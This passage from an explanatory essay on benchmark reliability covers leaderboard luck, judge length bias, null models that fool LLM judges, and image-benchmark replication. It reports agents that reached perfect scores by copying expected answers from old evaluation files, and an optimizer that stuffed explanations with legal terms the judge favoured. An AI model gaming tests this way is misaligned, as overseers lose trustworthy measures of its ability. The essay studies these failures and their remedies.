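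A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for luck alone. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal versions would be rated about 14 points too high. Arena also pointed out that people keep voting after a model's release, which dilutes the early luck. If 3,000 lucky votes raise a rating by 11 points, another 3,000 votes would halve the excess. A benchmark with fixed prompts and a fixed judge has no later votes to correct a lucky score.

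Both sides had a stake in the dispute, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The researchers recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena continued to allow many versions, but said that if a developer had tested more than 10 in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

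The released model can also differ from the tested one. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customized for human preference. Under Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, developers must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

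Developers can also raise a model's score on a model-judged benchmark by training it on similar prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result doesn't apply to its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge.

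### What length control repaired

AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing one model. Its judge preferred long answers, which became a serious problem once developers competed on the benchmark. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

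They corrected for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three terms:

P(win) = logistic(model + length + prompt)

The model term represents the tested model's quality relative to the baseline, and the prompt term represents how hard each prompt is for the baseline. The length term grows with the difference in length between the two answers but levels off when the difference is large. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what it would be if both answers were equally long.

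The concise and detailed versions then scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

Length control removes only a bias developers know about. They can add terms for other features, such as lists, but each needs its own measurement. The correction also created a new weakness. When the researchers manipulated a model's outputs to exploit it, the win rate rose from 3.7% under the old scoring to 25.9% with length control. A change to the regression lowered this to 12.2%.

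Later in 2024, Zheng and colleagues demonstrated a much larger failure. They built "null models", which give the same answer to every prompt. The table compares their best null model's scores with the highest verified scores of real models at the time.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
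| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

A person would never prefer these answers. The researchers designed them without using the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have helped. Length control raised the null model's AlpacaEval score from 76.9% to 86.5% because the constant answer was short.

These results are for a GPT-4 judge from 2023, and anyone who reads the outputs would notice the trick. Judges have improved greatly since then, but researchers still use AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo, as Umer and colleagues did in 2026. Some newer judges still accept a lone "{" as a correct answer.

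### Agents that improve against a fixed test suite

Developers increasingly let a language model tune their AI agents. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes systems in which one model rewrites an agent's instructions, runs the agent on a fixed set of test cases, and keeps the changes that raise the score. The tests covered contract review, legal compliance and code quality.

The agent scored 100% on one suite of 47 contract cases because it found files from earlier evaluations that contained the expected answers, and copied them. In a clean sandbox without file access, it passed only 32 cases (68.1%). On each of the six suites where this happened, agents scored 100% with access to such files, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The judge followed its instructions correctly, since the copied answers matched what it was told to look for.

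In another case, the optimizer did exploit the judge. It detected that the judge favoured certain legal terms and had the agent use them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding problems in the documents.

A mistake elsewhere in the test could also lead the optimizer to make the agent worse. A software bug labelled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant, so the agent lost points for correctly reporting the omission. The optimizer responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

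The code-quality judge agreed with 80% of the labels on its tuning set of 15 directories, but with only 51.9% on the full set of 54. The full set includes the tuning set, so the judge matched the labels on only about 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%. Engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, but a language model tuned to agree with the engineers scored the other 39, so some of the drop may come from the change in labels rather than from overfitting.

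Rewriting the scoring rules didn't improve agreement on the full set. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score raised the number of matches from 23 to 28. The paper presents this as the only reliable gain, but the original prompt had produced 25 matches, and each figure comes from a single run.

### Why image benchmarks held up

A benchmark can remain useful after years of reuse. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new versions of both for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took images from the original sources and followed the original selection procedures as closely as they could.

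Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet set, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each extra point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If developers had been fitting their models to the old images, those gains should have been smaller on the new sets. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, ImageNet accuracy returned almost to its original level.

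The damage may have been limited partly because the classifiers were so similar. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that a test set stays reliable through more reuse when the models tested on it are similar. In the example with 27 versions, correlated errors also reduced how much luck could raise the selected version's score.

This evidence reduces the concern that scores reflect luck, but it doesn't address bias in the judge. An image's label stays the same whatever a classifier answers, so the answer can't change what counts as correct. When a language model is the judge, the wording of an answer can influence the verdict. A model that has learned to exploit the judge would therefore keep both its inflated score and its rank on fresh prompts.

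### The theory of reusing a test set

Luck could inflate scores in machine learning competitions long before language models were used as judges. Suppose a test has 805 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a participant submits 100 sets of random guesses. By chance, some sets score above 50% and some below. The participant reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets, so that each set is right slightly more than half the time, and takes a majority vote for each question. The combined answers would score about 61% on this test but only 50% on new questions.

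The attack works because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reduces this information by publishing a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point, a participant at 50% who submits a version that scores 50.6% sees 50% again and can't tell whether the change helped.

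Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's largest error is at most a constant multiple of (log(k)/n)^(1/3). Under the competition site Kaggle's ordinary system, which limits how often participants submit and how precise the scores are, the error can grow with √k. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a participant opens several accounts, the number of test items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

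Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a related method for analysts who have their own training data. Their algorithm compares a result on the training data with the same result on hidden test data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the test result with added random noise. With a test set of n items, the algorithm can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the two results differ no more than about n² times.

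Both methods keep a model's score on the test set close to its average score on new data, but they don't test whether that average measures quality. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, asking the baseline model for detailed answers raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%. The model was no better, but the gain would recur on new prompts, so it is a real improvement by the theory's standard. The Ladder would publish it because it also exceeds any reasonable margin.

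### Remedies in current use

| Remedy | Effect on luck | Effect on judge bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts | Removes luck from earlier selection | None |
| Hidden prompts | Prevent memorization, but not lucky selection | None |
| Limits on submissions or feedback | Slow its growth | Slow the search for exploits |
| A different judge | Little | Removes errors that the new judge doesn't share |
| An impossible test case | None | None, but can reveal leaked answers |

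Fresh prompts are most useful after the developer has chosen a version. If the developer tests several versions on the new prompts and keeps the best, luck will inflate the new score too. Part of the original test can serve the same purpose if nobody uses it for tuning. In the largest suite of the self-improving agent study, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. The similar gains are encouraging, but the gain on the held-back cases amounts to only two cases.

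Prompts are also hard to keep hidden, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers requires sending the prompts there. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data.

Replacing the judge is the only remedy in the table that can correct bias directly. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each grade five models. All three ranked the models in the same order, but their scores differed considerably. Mistral Large had a win rate of 28.2% when Claude graded it and 45.5% when it graded itself. A benchmark that changes judges therefore has to regrade the old models before comparing them with new ones. The new judge may also share some of the old one's errors, as members of a panel often do.

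HELM, a large open-source collection of language-model benchmarks, stopped adding new evaluations on June 1, 2026. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that evaluations may break when companies change or retire the models those evaluations depend on.

By mistake, one of the 47 contract cases in the self-improving agent study required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation. No honest agent would do so, and the developers discovered the copied answers because the cheating runs had passed this case. They now plant impossible cases deliberately and investigate any perfect score before accepting it. This check takes one test case, but an agent that copies only some of the answers could avoid detection. It would also miss an agent that flatters the judge, like the one that filled its explanations with legal terms, because that agent could still fail the impossible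 case.
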